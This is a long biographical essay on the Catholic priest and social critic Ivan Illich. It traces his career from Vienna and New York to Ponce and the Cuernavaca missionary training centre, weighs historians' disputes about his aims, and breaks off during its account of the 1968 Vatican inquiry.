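# Ivan Illich (1926–2002): His Career from Parish Priest to Social Critic

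## From Vienna to Puerto Rico, 1926–1960

Ivan Illich (1926–2002) was a Catholic priest and social critic from Vienna. He ran a training centre for missionaries in Cuernavaca, Mexico, in the 1960s and became famous in the 1970s for his books against schools, medicine and fast transport. People still dispute whether he meant the centre to help the Church's missions or to wreck them, what the Vatican wanted when it questioned him in 1968, and whether he had left his priestly vocation behind by the time he was a famous critic.

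- 1926: birth in Vienna, 4 September
- 1942: flight to Florence
- 1945: entry into the Capranica college, Rome
- 1951: ordination, Salzburg doctorate, move to New York
- 1956: vice-rectorship in Ponce, Puerto Rico
- 1960: dismissal from Ponce
- 1961: opening of the Cuernavaca centre
- 1968: questioning at the Vatican
- 1969: withdrawal from public ministry
- 1971: *Deschooling Society*
- 1976: closure of the Cuernavaca centre
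- 2002: death in Bremen, 2 December

### What the biography rests on

Illich left few records of his life, partly by choice. The Canadian broadcaster David Cayley, in *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him*, recalls that enemies of the Cuernavaca centre shot at Illich and beat him with chains. To protect themselves, he and his colleagues often destroyed their letters or never kept them, and they continued to do so after the danger had passed. Illich also objected to biography on principle. He told Cayley that nobody could write his because it was "hidden".

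Much of what is known about the early years comes from Illich himself, who talked to Cayley in 1988, 1997 and 1999 about events up to sixty years earlier. By then he had a strong view of what his life had been about. In 1996 he told a group of Catholic philosophers that his books on schooling and other subjects had all along traced how gifts of grace turned into modern horrors. Milana (2014), in *Ivan Illich, Breaking the Silence*, quotes the speech but cautions against giving it too much weight. Milana is the Italian researcher who has looked most closely at the years up to 1951, but his biography of Illich has been slow to appear, and Fouilloux (2020), in *Ivan ILLICH, Celebrare la consapevolezza. Opere complete. Volume I*, was still asking for it. The evidence is better from the mid-1950s on, because Hartch (2015), in *The Prophet of Cuernavaca*, could draw on letters and diaries of the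 time.

Even basic dates are uncertain. Altronovecento's *Ivan Illich* dates the family's departure from Austria to 1941, and Cayley dates the ordination to 1950. The chronology above follows Gaudio's *La ricezione di Ivan Illich in Italia*, which places Illich in Florence from 1942, and Hartch and Fouilloux, who both date the ordination to 1951.

### Family, flight and studies

Illich's father, Piero, was a Croatian Catholic whose family had an estate on the island of Brač, off the Dalmatian coast. His mother, Ellen, came from a German-speaking family of Jewish descent; according to Fouilloux, she became a Protestant and then a Catholic. Illich grew up between Vienna and his grandfather's house on the island. His parents' circle included the poet Rainer Maria Rilke and the French philosopher Jacques Maritain.

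After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the authorities counted Illich as half-Aryan only while his father, Piero, was alive, Hartch writes, and when Piero died the family had to flee to Italy. Illich finished school in Florence and then, by his own account, studied chemistry and crystallography at the university, mainly to get an identity card under a false name. Gaudio notes that no documents have yet been found to confirm these studies, but their absence proves little if he enrolled under a false name in wartime. Illich also played a small part in the resistance. He spoke perfect German and got some officers to reveal a plan to take Italian livestock north with the retreating army, then helped drive as many cows as possible into the mountains. He did not call this heroic, but said that resistance had come naturally to him ever since.

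Why Illich became a priest is unclear. He had loved the liturgy as a child. He also remembered deciding at twelve, just before the Nazis entered Vienna, that he would never "give children" to his grandfather's house, because Europe was heading into something evil. He was eleven when they arrived in March 1938, which is a reason for some caution about such memories. Hartch dates his decision to become a priest to 1944. Illich would say only that it had been unreasonable and that he did not understand it.

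From 1945 to 1950 he lived in Rome at the Capranica, a prestigious college for future priests, and studied philosophy and theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University. According to *Ivan Illich at the Capranica College (1945-1950)*, part of a larger study of his education, he developed "humanly and spiritually" at the college. Illich fondly described the Gregorian's teaching as being of the most traditional and obscurantist type. He wrote a thesis there on the theologian Romano Guardini.

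Illich's most important teacher was Maritain, who was France's ambassador to the Vatican from 1945 to 1948 and held a seminar on Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. Maritain was a neo-Thomist, one of a group of philosophers who thought Aquinas's principles could still settle questions about politics, art or education. Illich took from the seminar a way of thinking more than a set of answers. He later said Aquinas gave him an "architecture" that let him move between Kant, Freud and the world of Islam "without getting dispersed". Hartch bases much of his interpretation on this influence. In Hartch's reading, Illich lived intellectually in the thirteenth century and looked at the twentieth as a visitor would, so he could question things everyone around him took for granted. If that is right, it helps explain why Illich was so radical about how the Church ran itself and so conventional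 in his prayers.

After the war, Illich wanted to return to Austria but lacked papers. He enrolled at the University of Salzburg after a lawyer told him that doing so would make him a legal resident. Two historians there interested him, and under one of them, the Benedictine Albert Auer, he wrote a doctoral dissertation on Arnold Toynbee, the British historian who compared the rise and fall of whole civilisations. Illich examined the philosophical basis of Toynbee's method, or how anyone can claim to know history on that scale. The dissertation stayed unpublished until Milana included it in the Italian collected works in 2020. La Civiltà Cattolica's *Celebrare la consapevolezza* remarks that it may surprise readers who know only the later Illich.

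Illich could have had a career in Rome. Giovanni Battista Montini, then a senior official in the Vatican's Secretariat of State and later Pope Paul VI, wanted him to enter the academy that trains the Church's diplomats, but Illich preferred to become a professor. In 1951 he sailed for the United States to work at Princeton on a second, post-doctoral thesis about the medieval scholar Albertus Magnus.

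### The New York parish, 1951–1956

Illich dropped the plan almost as soon as he arrived. On his first evening in New York, as he told it, he came across a Puerto Rican street market at 108th Street and Park Avenue. Family friends had been telling him how much they feared the Puerto Rican newcomers. He spent the next two days walking around the neighbourhood, then asked for parish work among Puerto Ricans. Cardinal Francis Spellman, the archbishop of New York, gladly agreed and sent him to the Church of the Incarnation in Washington Heights, in upper Manhattan.

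Illich learned Spanish quickly. He brought social workers into the parish, ran camps for children and started an employment agency. He spent his holidays in the Puerto Rican mountains, riding from chapel to chapel to say Mass and to baptise and marry people. On at least one night he slept on the altar steps.

What Illich saw in Puerto Rico shaped his complaint about the Church in New York, whose treatment of the Puerto Ricans he called a "scandal". His fellow priests, most of them Irish Americans, judged the migrants by the habits of their own parishes and found people who missed Mass, left children unbaptised and lived together without a church wedding. Many Catholic social scientists likewise concluded that the faith in Latin America generally was substandard and needed repair. Illich thought they had mistaken a shortage of priests for a lack of religion. Puerto Ricans lived scattered over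 steep hills, far from any church, and their "bad habits" came from that history. Yet they asked their parents' blessing before going out, crossed themselves at the door and covered their walls with holy pictures. Their chatter during services annoyed Illich at first, but he came to hear it as the talk of people at home in their father's house.

In *Puerto Ricans in New York*, Illich (1956) called the migrants "not foreigners, yet foreign". They were American citizens, but their culture differed more from the city's than that of any earlier European migrants, and Catholic leaders had no precedent to follow. He warned that priests who misunderstood these parishioners could seriously damage their souls. His one steady ally was Joseph Fitzpatrick, a sociologist at Fordham University and a member of the Jesuits, the largest Catholic religious order. *Foreword to Spiritual care of Puerto Rican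 migrants* (Illich, Ferree and Fitzpatrick, 1955) introduced the report of a first conference on the subject, held in San Juan in April 1955.

Illich made his name the same year with a celebration of the feast of San Juan, Puerto Rico's patron saint. Spellman had tried holding it in St Patrick's Cathedral, but hardly any Puerto Ricans had come. Illich suggested holding it outdoors, as people did on the island, and a reported 35,000 came to the Fordham campus. Spellman remembered this success, and Hartch credits him with making Illich the youngest monsignor in the United States in August 1957. Monsignor is an honorary title that the pope grants to a priest without making him a bishop. Spellman was a conservative, and Illich did not especially like him, although he thought him pious and unusually shrewd. Spellman still supported Illich until his own death in 1967, and Illich probably could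 not have gone so far without him.

### Ponce, 1956–1960

In 1956 Spellman sent Illich to Ponce, on Puerto Rico's southern coast, as vice-rector of the Catholic University. Fitzpatrick admired Illich but had advised the rector against the appointment. "John is not the kind of man who moves smoothly," Fitzpatrick wrote that year, using the name Illich went by in New York. He expected Illich to make enemies in any official post.

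At the university Illich founded the Institute of Intercultural Communication. It trained hundreds of priests and sisters from New York, along with some teachers, social workers, police officers and firefighters who dealt with Puerto Ricans at home. Students drilled spoken Spanish intensively, did fieldwork, and studied the island's poetry, history and songs. They ate plain local food and travelled into the mountains on foot or on horseback. Illich stopped being punctual so that they would get used to other people's sense of time.

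The language course also had a religious purpose. An educated adult beginning Spanish cannot be witty or authoritative in it, and must rely on the patience of the people he came to instruct. Illich valued this as "a deep experience of poverty, of weakness, and of dependence". He called the wider idea missionary poverty and took it from the Incarnation, the Christian belief that God became man. Christ had entered a world not his own, and a missionary should do the same. Illich thought it much harder to give up childhood convictions "about what is and is not done" than to leave friends and comforts. In a meditation for his students he praised a priest who sits on a bus and listens in silence while a peasant describes a sick goat. The priest's opposite was the missionary who has memorised pious phrases and cannot listen.

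Illich had a low opinion of the American clergy already on the island, and it got worse over time. They believed, with some reason, that they had revived a neglected Church by supplying it with priests, nuns, schools and money. Illich replied that they had never tried to understand it. He once asked a group of them who had served there for years to recommend some Puerto Rican poetry, and none had read any. This supports his criticism, though the priests could fairly have answered that they had been busy building schools.

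His doubts were also spreading beyond the Church. He met Everett Reimer and other friends in a wooden shack above the Caribbean to criticise Operation Bootstrap, the government's programme to industrialise the island. He tried to explain "planning" to the elderly Maritain, who was baffled at first and then asked whether it was not a sin, a new variety of presumption. In 1957 he joined the board that governed education in Puerto Rico and found it, he told Cayley, "ridiculously similar" to a religious body. In the autumn of 1959 he spent forty days in silence at a hermitage in the Algerian Sahara. By then he felt he had done more or less what he wanted to in Puerto Rico.

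### The quarrel with Bishop McManus

The island's governor, Luis Muñoz Marín, was popular, and his government had made Puerto Rico richer. James McManus, the Brooklyn-born bishop of Ponce, did not deny this. But in a pastoral letter (an open letter from a bishop to his people) quoted by Time, he charged that the government "disregards its obligations with respect to the divine laws". He meant mainly that it permitted birth control and sterilisation, which the Church holds to be gravely wrong.

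On 2 July 1960 McManus and Archbishop James Davis of San Juan published letters which, according to the contemporary article *Church politics in Puerto Rico*, criticised all three existing parties for supporting such laws. If no party would oppose the laws, Catholics on an island that was about 90 per cent Catholic had nobody to vote for. The bishops backed the Christian Action Party to fill this gap, and it gathered 82,000 signatures in three months.

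The governor's party then put into its platform a paragraph that appealed to the "general consensus" of Puerto Ricans on which acts the law should forbid. To the bishops this was worse than any single law, because it seemed to let a majority decide what was right. On 18 October, as Meisler, in *The Governor and the Bishops*, relates, they attacked the paragraph in a joint letter. Before the election they went further and warned that Catholics who voted for Muñoz Marín's party would "inevitably" sin, a phrase quoted in Time's *When Is Voting a Sin?*

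Illich had publicly opposed the new party in July. He later gave three reasons. As a historian, he thought it broke with the American separation of Church and state. As a politician, he expected it to fail because Catholics lacked the strength to support a serious platform, and he expected a weak Church to lose what prestige it had as a result. As a theologian, he held that the Church must condemn injustice but may never speak for a particular party.

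The forecast proved accurate. Muñoz Marín won 58 per cent of the vote in November, and the Catholic party got about 51,000 votes, according to Time's *Blow to the Bishops*. This was roughly one vote in fifteen, and far fewer than the signatures the party had collected. Illich's surviving statement of the prediction dates from after the affair, so he may have sharpened it, but he had certainly taken his side before the vote. The theological point is harder to judge. Illich agreed that bishops should denounce bad laws. McManus could answer that he was doing this, and that when every party supports a wrong, denouncing it will always sound like politics. But McManus went beyond denunciation when he and Davis sponsored their own candidates, and there Illich's objection seems stronger.

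McManus also objected to Illich's conduct, regardless of who was right about the party. McManus later said he had told Illich that he could think what he liked about the bishops but must not use the university to promote his views, and that Illich only criticised the bishops more. For a bishop with a Catholic university in his diocese, this was a problem of discipline, and a priest in Illich's position owed him some obedience.

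McManus then forbade priests to attend a dinner with the governor, and Illich went anyway. In September McManus ordered him to leave his post. The dinner finally prompted the order, but McManus's October letter to Illich focused on a more serious complaint, that Illich was still working against the Christian party and with men who proclaimed "heretical doctrine as official policy". McManus wrote that his presence was "dangerous to the Diocese of Ponce". Spellman still supported Illich, but McManus had authority over the diocese, so Illich returned to New York.

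## Training missionaries in Cuernavaca, 1961–1967

### A tenth of the clergy

When Illich left Puerto Rico, his next job was partly arranged. The Catholic Church wanted to send thousands of North Americans to Latin America and needed people to train them. The plan came from John Considine, a priest of the American missionary order Maryknoll. In his 1946 book *Call for Forty Thousand*, he had argued that Latin America needed thousands more priests to match the United States' ratio of one for every thousand Catholics. Europe and the United States would supply them until the region could train its own. By 1960 Considine headed the Latin America Bureau of the National Catholic Welfare Conference, the American bishops' organisation.

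The Vatican adopted the idea, and on 17 August 1961 its official Agostino Casaroli asked North American religious orders to send a tenth of their members to Latin America within ten years. Hartch writes that Considine, who was in the audience, felt a "secret pleasure" because the figure came from his own proposal to the Vatican. Pope Paul VI proposed the same target to the American dioceses in 1964. Lay Catholics could also go for two to five years as Papal Volunteers for Latin America.

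There was a serious case for sending foreign priests to Latin America. Only a priest can say Mass or hear confessions, and millions of Latin Americans lived too far from a priest to see one often. Catholic lay groups from across the region met in Peru in 1953 and concluded that most Latin Americans were Catholic in name only. Migrants were crowding into slums around the cities. Protestants were winning converts, and after the Cuban revolution of 1959 many bishops expected communists to win over the poor. Priests take years to train, so under the Church's existing rules the quickest remedy was to bring them in from countries that had more.

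The fear of communism also tied the plan to American foreign policy. On the day Casaroli spoke, governments meeting in Uruguay launched the Alliance for Progress, President Kennedy's aid programme for Latin America. Cardinal Richard Cushing of Boston, a friend of the Kennedys, supported both the plan and the Alliance. *The Center for Intercultural Formation, Cuernavaca, Mexico, Its Reports (1962-1967)* (Bruno-Jofré and Igelmo Zaldívar, 2014) describes an exchange between Cushing and the Brazilian bishop Hélder Câmara at a bishops' meeting in 1959. Câmara said that misery and hunger were more serious than the communist danger. Cushing responded by offering 25,000 copies of a book on communism by J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director.

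### The centre and its three names

Considine had seen Illich's institute in Ponce and wanted him to train the volunteers. But Paul Tanner, the general secretary of the bishops' organisation, refused to give Illich an official post, so Fordham University in New York sponsored the new centre. Fordham's president, Laurence McGinley, became Illich's superior. The Latin America Bureau is usually said to have given $75,000 to start the centre, but Hartch reports a grant of $40,000 and a $12,000 loan from Fordham.

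Illich chose Cuernavaca, a resort city about an hour's drive from Mexico City, largely because of its bishop, Sergio Méndez Arceo. Méndez Arceo was a reformer who had removed the Baroque altar and most of the statues from his cathedral. In October 1960 Illich visited him unannounced and said, "I would like to start a center for de-Yankeefication," and the two men talked for nine hours.

Illich worked through three bodies, which writers often confuse:

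| Body | Years | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Intercultural Formation (CIF) | 1960–1967 | Parent body, with its office at Fordham; paid for the publications |
| Centro de Investigaciones Culturales (CIC) | 1961–1966 | Ran the courses and housed the students in Cuernavaca's old Hotel Chulavista |
| Centro Intercultural de Documentación (CIDOC) | 1963–1976 | Began as a documentation programme inside CIC; from 1966 the only one operating in Cuernavaca |

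This is why sources date "the centre" to 1960, 1961 or 1963. Hartch and others use "CIF" for the whole training operation, which had a counterpart in Brazil, first at Anápolis and then at Petrópolis.

### Spanish and shock treatment

The first course ran from 19 June to 6 October 1961. Its sixty-two students included fifteen priests, ten nuns and thirty-five lay people, most of them Americans under thirty-five. They studied Spanish for at least five hours a day in groups of no more than four, with three hours of drills, one in the language laboratory and one of conversation or grammar. The teachers were local people in their twenties. Illich thought the course would soon be the best of its kind in the world, and he cared about its quality because it would attract the most capable volunteers.

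The students also studied Latin American history, economics and politics. They read Castro and Mao, and a veteran of Mexico's Catholic uprising of the 1920s lectured to them on American interference. Students called the rest of the programme "the shock-treatment approach". On the first day Illich told them he had opened the centre to limit the damage they would do. He shouted "I hate Yankees" at a nun from New Jersey. He asked a class whether they loved "Pedro", an imaginary migrant to Mexico City, for himself or because they loved God in him, and told them the second answer was wrong.

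Illich did this partly from a taste for drama, but also because he believed that a missionary who panicked at such questions would get in the way of the mission. He thought many volunteers were running away from home or looking for adventure without knowing it. In a 1962 open letter, he warned an imaginary volunteer called "Mary" that she was fooling herself if she took her wish for freedom and experience for total dedication to God.

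Students were under constant pressure. Marguerite Dussault, a French Canadian who attended in 1962, said the North American students felt "like criminals being pursued". Priests on the third course sent a list of complaints to Illich, Considine and Cushing. But Charles Burton called the first course the greatest experience of his life, and Méndez Arceo said he sometimes wept to see elderly priests "shed their old selves" there. The centre was also devout, with two Masses every morning and prayer in the chapel through Thursday nights. In 1966 Illich and a visiting musician, Jean Marc Le Clerc, put together a Mass for mariachi band, which Cuernavaca cathedral still used every Sunday in 2009.

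Only thirty-two of the sixty-two students finished the first course. The total usually given for 1961–65 is 408 students, but the published breakdown (240 from the United States, 130 from Canada and 28 from Europe) adds up to 398.

### A new direction in 1964

CIF also published a journal, *CIF Reports*, which at first printed mainly course material. In February 1964 Illich became its editor and announced that research and documentation would count for more than training. A committee of Illich and two trusted colleagues replaced the board, on which Considine had sat. The journal began reprinting articles from all over Latin America, many of them hostile to American policy and some by Marxists.

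Illich also helped the liberation theology movement, which reads the Gospel from the situation of the poor and oppressed, though he never joined it. Some of its founders, including the Peruvian priest Gustavo Gutiérrez, met in Petrópolis in 1964 at Illich's invitation. There Gutiérrez proposed that theology should be "critical reflection on praxis", meaning on what Christians do. Camilo Torres, a Colombian priest who later joined the guerrillas and died fighting in 1966, sat on CIF's advisory board. Illich disliked the movement's Marxist analysis and its faith in progress. He also objected when it drew the Church into party politics, much as he had objected to Bishop McManus's party in Puerto Rico.

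### The two articles of 1967

In January 1967 Illich openly attacked the missionary plan in "The Seamy Side of Charity," an article in the Jesuit magazine *America*. He noted that the plan called for a tenth of the American clergy and religious, more than 22,500 people, yet halfway through the decade the number in South America had risen by only 1,622. Illich called this a flop and asked whether Catholics should feel disappointed or relieved.

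He first argued that foreign money made Latin American bishops dependent. European Catholic agencies were sending more than $25 million a year, and American donors added to it. The bishops used this money to build schools, universities and radio stations that their own people could not afford to run. These institutions then needed more foreign money, and bishops who might have learned to manage on less became "abject beggars".

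Foreign priests had a similar effect. Illich thought Latin America had too many clergy, many of them busy with paperwork or private schools for the better-off. Because foreigners filled the empty parishes, bishops did not have to consider letting unpaid lay people do most of the work, ordaining married men as deacons, or holding services in homes. This is probably the best argument in the article, because it holds even if every missionary is kind and competent.

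The political argument caused the offence. Illich argued that American priests were arriving with the Alliance for Progress and CIA projects, and seemed to bless them. He called the Alliance "a bone thrown to the dog" and wrote that the American missionary tended to become "a colonial power's lackey chaplain", usually without knowing it. He added that the rich could always decide not to give, while the poor could hardly refuse. He took up a proposal by the American Jesuit Daniel Berrigan to send nobody and nothing for three years.

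In the article, Illich admitted that every foreign priest had enriched somebody's life, but said that he would describe only the harm. He gave few figures for it. He also knew that his position could hurt people. He had once stopped the Church from handing out food in a hungry district, and he still remembered a voice telling him that he would have children's deaths on his conscience.

In June the Chicago magazine The Critic published "The Vanishing Clergyman", in which Illich applied the same criticism to the whole Church. He called it "the world's largest non-governmental bureaucracy" and argued that it had lost its relevance to the Gospel because it ran so smoothly. He wanted far fewer full-time clergy. Ordained laymen who earned their living elsewhere would lead congregations, and priests would no longer have to be celibate. People who chose celibacy would take the vow only after years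 of living that way in the world, as testimony to a life they had shown they could lead. Anyone who wanted such a Church would expect sending more conventional priests only to delay it.

### The replies

*America* printed a group of responses in March 1967. Renato Poblete, a Chilean Jesuit who had taught at Cuernavaca, pointed out that Illich, who used to insist that there was no single Latin America, was now generalising about all of it. Poblete wrote that American priests were not necessarily agents of American companies or the CIA. He added that the Church had always moved people and ideas between countries, and that Latin America had benefited.

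Poblete was right to object to Illich's generalisations. His defence of the priests is weaker, because when Illich called them agents, "albeit unconscious", he was describing their effect, not accusing them of working for anyone. Poblete also said little about the argument concerning dependence on American interests.

Joseph Fitzpatrick, Illich's old ally from New York, told readers that Illich had packed ten years of "ideological missiles" into one article. He thought Illich had found a real failure in American missions that badly needed correcting. He wrote that it would be a tragedy if readers dismissed the article as anti-American or uncharitable towards priests.

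Illich lost some of his local support because of "The Vanishing Clergyman". In a public letter that July, Méndez Arceo called its picture of the Church a caricature. He wrote that Illich had left out the Church's tradition, its supernatural side and the human values behind its structures, and seemed to want those structures to disappear when they needed renewal. The bishop feared that the article would discourage people and judged its publication in Mexico "a serious error". He and Illich stayed friends. Méndez Arceo was not a defender of the old order, so his objection is harder to dismiss than a conservative's would be.

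### Sabotage, a change of mind, or neither

Historians disagree about when Illich turned against the missionary plan, and about whether he turned against mission itself.

Hartch thinks Illich meant to obstruct the plan from the start, and writes of an "anti-missionary plot". He traces it to a night in July 1960, when Illich was about to lose his post in Ponce and asked some friends what to do next. They decided to attract the most motivated volunteers with excellent training, then "either upset them or infiltrate their organizations". That year Illich also told Manuel Larraín, a leading Chilean bishop, that he was prepared to stop the missionaries from coming. Considine heard nothing of this. Illich praised his speeches and wrote to him about "your plans" for a centre that was mostly Illich's own idea. Hartch concludes that Illich may not have lied to Considine but certainly deceived him.

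On another reading, Illich accepted the papal project at first and lost faith in it gradually. Considine's bureau helped pay for the centre, Considine sat on the board, and the early issues of *CIF Reports* were fairly conventional. Bruno-Jofré and Igelmo Zaldívar find that criticism of the Church became much stronger with the third volume, which began in April 1964. They describe a "process of radicalization" that ended with the two articles of 1967.

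Cayley, in *A Review of Todd Hartch's The Prophet of Cuernavaca*, argues that Illich's idea of mission hardly changed. Illich had taught missionary poverty in Ponce before the centre in Mexico existed. In Germany in September 1963, he was still lecturing to religious orders on *Principles for the Training of Missionaries* (1963), and the next year he described mission as "the growth of the Church into new peoples". When Cayley asked him in 1999 about his opposition to American missions, Illich denied that he had ever opposed the Church's missionary work. He had denounced Considine's programme as a "caricature" of it. Cayley nevertheless agrees with Hartch that Illich misled Considine.

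Illich later described the centre's purposes as "basically subversive" and admitted that he had thought it legitimate to manipulate people to keep "development-obsessed do-gooders" out of Latin America. These recollections may not be fully reliable, because he liked a good story. Inner Explorations' *In Search of Ivan Illich* warns that tales told by Illich and others "obscured as much as they revealed".

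Letters from the time are better evidence, and they suggest that Illich formed his views early. In 1962 he urged Fitzpatrick to join him at CIF and so join "the revolution". In 1963 he wrote that Canadian religious superiors had delayed sending people because of what they learned at CIF, and he called the lack of new Canadian students "a success of CIF activity". According to Hartch, Illich also wrote "The Vanishing Clergyman" in 1959, eight years before he published it. Illich seems to have already held his views when the board changed in 1964, and to have stopped hiding them from his backers at that point.

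The dropout figures don't prove that CIF wanted to keep missionaries out, because a very demanding school that wanted good ones might also lose half its students. In one dispute, Illich defended a volunteer's right to withdraw without repaying her $550, on the grounds that people came to CIF to find out whether they were suited to the work. He also told students about his doubts on the first day. Considine visited at the end of the first course, after half the class had left, and was delighted with what he saw.

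Hartch seems right that Illich opposed the ten per cent plan from the beginning and hid this from the man who made the centre possible. Cayley seems right that Illich did not oppose mission as such. Letters by Illich from 1960 and 1961 setting out his aims could settle the first point, as could the board's minutes up to 1964. Staff reports on individual students, with records of where each went next, would show whether he turned away good candidates or only poor ones. El Colegio de México holds some of the centre's papers, and Considine's diary and letters survive, but Illich and his colleagues destroyed so many of their own letters that the best evidence may no longer exist.

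### Was he wrong about mission?

Hartch also objects on principle to what Illich did. Three popes and the bishops of two continents wanted the missionaries to go, and Hartch thinks it arrogant for one priest to decide he knew better. Cayley replies with a distinction Illich made between the Church as "She", the mystery of faith, and the Church as "It", the institution. Illich disputed only a policy of "It", not any doctrine. This is a fair answer to a charge of heresy, but it does less to excuse him for taking the institution's money to work against its policy.

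Hartch also objects that Christianity often spreads through bad missionaries. African churches grew out of colonial missions and are now thoroughly African. He argues that even a clumsy missionary starts a conversation between cultures that would not otherwise take place, and that Illich prevented thousands of these conversations. Cayley answers that Illich offered another way to preach the Gospel and that more people could have taken it up.

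The loss Hartch describes is real only if thousands of missionaries were ready to go, Illich was the reason they stayed at home, and they would have done more good than harm. Illich could not have turned away thousands in his own classrooms, which took in only about 400 people in five years. He had more influence on the heads of religious orders. CIF held twenty-three workshops for them, with twenty to thirty at each, and by 1965 Illich believed he had talked most of the orders out of any serious missionary effort. That was his own estimate, and he had reason to exaggerate his influence.

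The plan was also failing. It had reached about 7 per cent of its target by the time Illich attacked it in print, a shortfall that one critic can hardly explain. According to Catholic Books Review, most American enthusiasm for Catholic missions had gone by the early to mid-1970s, for complex reasons. The review also describes a student volunteer group that Illich scolded in 1968 with the words "To hell with good intentions". The group disappeared within a few years, but so did much of the movement around it.

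It is harder to say whether the missionaries who stayed at home would have done good. *The Seamy Side of Charity Revisited* (1987) reconsidered Illich's article in light of American missionaries' contributions to the renewal of the Latin American Church. The Catholic Labor Network credits returning missionaries with bringing home a passion for solidarity with the poor. Both accounts count against Illich's bleaker predictions. But they describe missionaries who went, some of them after his training, and who may have been better suited to the work than those who did not. Illich probably reduced the number of missionaries, but nobody has shown that this left the Latin American Church worse off.

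## The Vatican inquiry and the end of his public ministry, 1968–1969

### The complaints

People had been complaining to the Vatican about Illich for years before it questioned him. Hartch writes that in 1965 Archbishop Paul-Pierre Philippe, the secretary of the Vatican office for religious orders, objected to an article on psychoanalysis in *CIF Reports*. Illich replied that he did not endorse everything he printed. Philippe apparently took the matter to Pope Paul VI, and Illich heard that the pope had defended him.

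A course that the archdiocese of Mexico City held from 11 July to 19 August 1966 did more damage. It was for members of religious orders and the public, and Illich and some colleagues taught on it. Lee Hoinacki, a Dominican priest from the Cuernavaca centre, told the audience that religious life under vows "destroys personality and creates abnormal beings". Illich compared nuns to prostitutes because, he said, both gave up private love for "openness to all", and he likened convents to brothels. They had said such things in Cuernavaca for years, but now they were saying them to nuns on an official Church course. Hartch takes the remarks from a letter that Francisco Aguilera sent to the pope's delegate in Mexico the day after the course ended, and they may not be the speakers' exact words.

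After Illich published two articles in 1967, the council of Latin American bishops (CELAM) sent two monsignors, Lucio Gera and Candido Padim, to Cuernavaca to investigate. They found the articles "excessive" but thought Illich was trying to be faithful to the Church. They concluded that he did not endanger the Church in Latin America for the moment, but that putting pressure on him could. Gera was unlikely to be hostile to Illich, having been one of his guests at the Petrópolis meeting of 1964.

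In late 1967 several Mexican bishops asked Cardinal Spellman, Illich's patron, to call him back from Mexico to New York, where he still officially belonged. Spellman refused "until sustaining reasons are brought forth", as Time quoted him. In Rome, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, who headed the Pontifical Commission for Latin America, kept pressing the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith to investigate Illich. Philippe had become the Congregation's second-ranking official in June 1967.

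Spellman died on 2 December 1967. Ten days later Illich told Bishop Méndez Arceo that he would no longer perform pastoral duties in Cuernavaca, and he gave up the title of monsignor at about the same time. John Maguire, who ran the New York archdiocese until a new archbishop took over, twice ordered him home. Maguire explained that the Congregation was pressing him and that Illich risked penalties under Church law. But when Illich promised to answer within a few weeks, Maguire telegraphed that he could disregard the letter. On 16 January 1968 Illich wrote that, of his own will, he would perform no public priestly function until further notice. He would not leave Mexico, because he had signed a five-year contract with CIDOC with Spellman's approval.

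### The summons

Franjo Šeper, a Croatian cardinal, became head of the Congregation on 8 January 1968 and soon informed Illich that he was under investigation. In March the pope's delegate in Mexico, Guido del Mestri, warned Illich that Šeper wanted a report on his thought and personality. On 7 June the Mexican bishops discussed Illich at length but did not condemn him.

The immediate cause of the summons was a conversation on a flight in Brazil. Illich apparently told Bishop Adalberto Almeida Merino that he had been initiated into an Afro-Brazilian religion with many gods, that he could make "millions of pesos" by selling information about Latin America, and that he was going to Rome to stop the pope from visiting Bogotá. Illich liked to shock people and may have been teasing. Almeida talked about the conversation, other bishops told del Mestri, and del Mestri ordered Almeida to write a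 detailed account. Almeida protested that it had been "a simple and spontaneous conversation". The letters from Almeida that Hartch cites date from July, but del Mestri told Illich on 10 June that Šeper wanted to see him in Rome, so del Mestri may have first acted on what others had told him. He mentioned only the rumour about the Afro-Brazilian religion. Illich was annoyed because he was sure that this was not the real issue.

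### The session of 17 June

Almost everything known about the session comes from Illich. He described it to Edward Fiske, the religion editor of the New York Times, whose article appeared on 4 February 1969, more than seven months after the session. By then Illich was in open dispute with the Congregation. The retellings differ in small ways. In Time's version the table in the interrogation room held only a black crucifix, while in Hartch's it was covered with newspaper and magazine articles.

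As Illich told it, Šeper received him kindly and chatted with him in Serbo-Croatian. An official named Luigi de Magistris then led him to an underground room, where a man in a black cassock introduced himself only as "your judge". When pressed, the man, Monsignor Giuseppe Casoria, gave his surname. Illich refused to take an oath of secrecy and demanded the questions in writing. Casoria and de Magistris consulted Šeper, who agreed. Later that day Illich received a typed list of eighty-five questions at the Capranica, his old college, and began to laugh as he read it.

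Some of the questions were about his beliefs. The Congregation wanted to know whether he was seeking a Church without doctrine, hierarchy or clergy, and asked, "What do you think of heaven and hell, and also of limbo?" Stranger questions concerned his part in the kidnapping of the archbishop of Guatemala and his relations with the Mexican writers Octavio Paz and Carlos Fuentes. The Congregation also asked him to respond to unnamed people who found him "petulant, adventurous, imprudent, fanatical, and hypnotizing".

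The list is better documented than the scene in the basement. Newspapers in the United States, Mexico and Italy printed it in 1969, according to *Roma condiciona la asistencia de sacerdotes al "CIDOC" de Cuernavaca*, a commentary published that year in the journal Estudios Centroamericanos. The commentary criticizes Illich but treats the list as genuine.

Illich did not answer the questions. In an eight-page letter to Šeper, dated 18 June, he wrote that their form "seems designed to wreck any hope of a human and Christian dialogue". He affirmed his faith in Christ, the visible Church and the authority of the pope. But he refused to defend himself, citing Christ's advice that a man who is asked for his coat should hand over his shirt too.

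He delivered the letter in person. Illich recalled that Šeper embraced him and sent him off with the words "Get going, get going, and do not come back." Illich was amazed because he recognised the end of a story in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Christ returns to earth during the Spanish Inquisition. The Grand Inquisitor locks him up for giving people more freedom than they can bear, then releases him and tells him never to return. *Truculent Priest* (Dublin Review of Books, 2015) assumes that Šeper meant the allusion. Hartch is more careful and only asks what it would imply if he did. Illich is the only source for the words, and if he and Šeper were again speaking Serbo-Croatian, the English is a translation. Šeper may simply have been telling a man he liked to stay out of trouble.

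### The case on each side

The Congregation had better reasons to question Illich than its list suggests. He had told nuns that their vows damaged them and that convents were like brothels, so he could expect his superiors to ask whether he still believed in religious life. In "The Vanishing Clergyman" he had also attacked mandatory priestly celibacy. Celibacy is a matter of Church law rather than doctrine, so proposing to change it was not heresy, but he was publicly belittling a rule that other priests had promised to keep.

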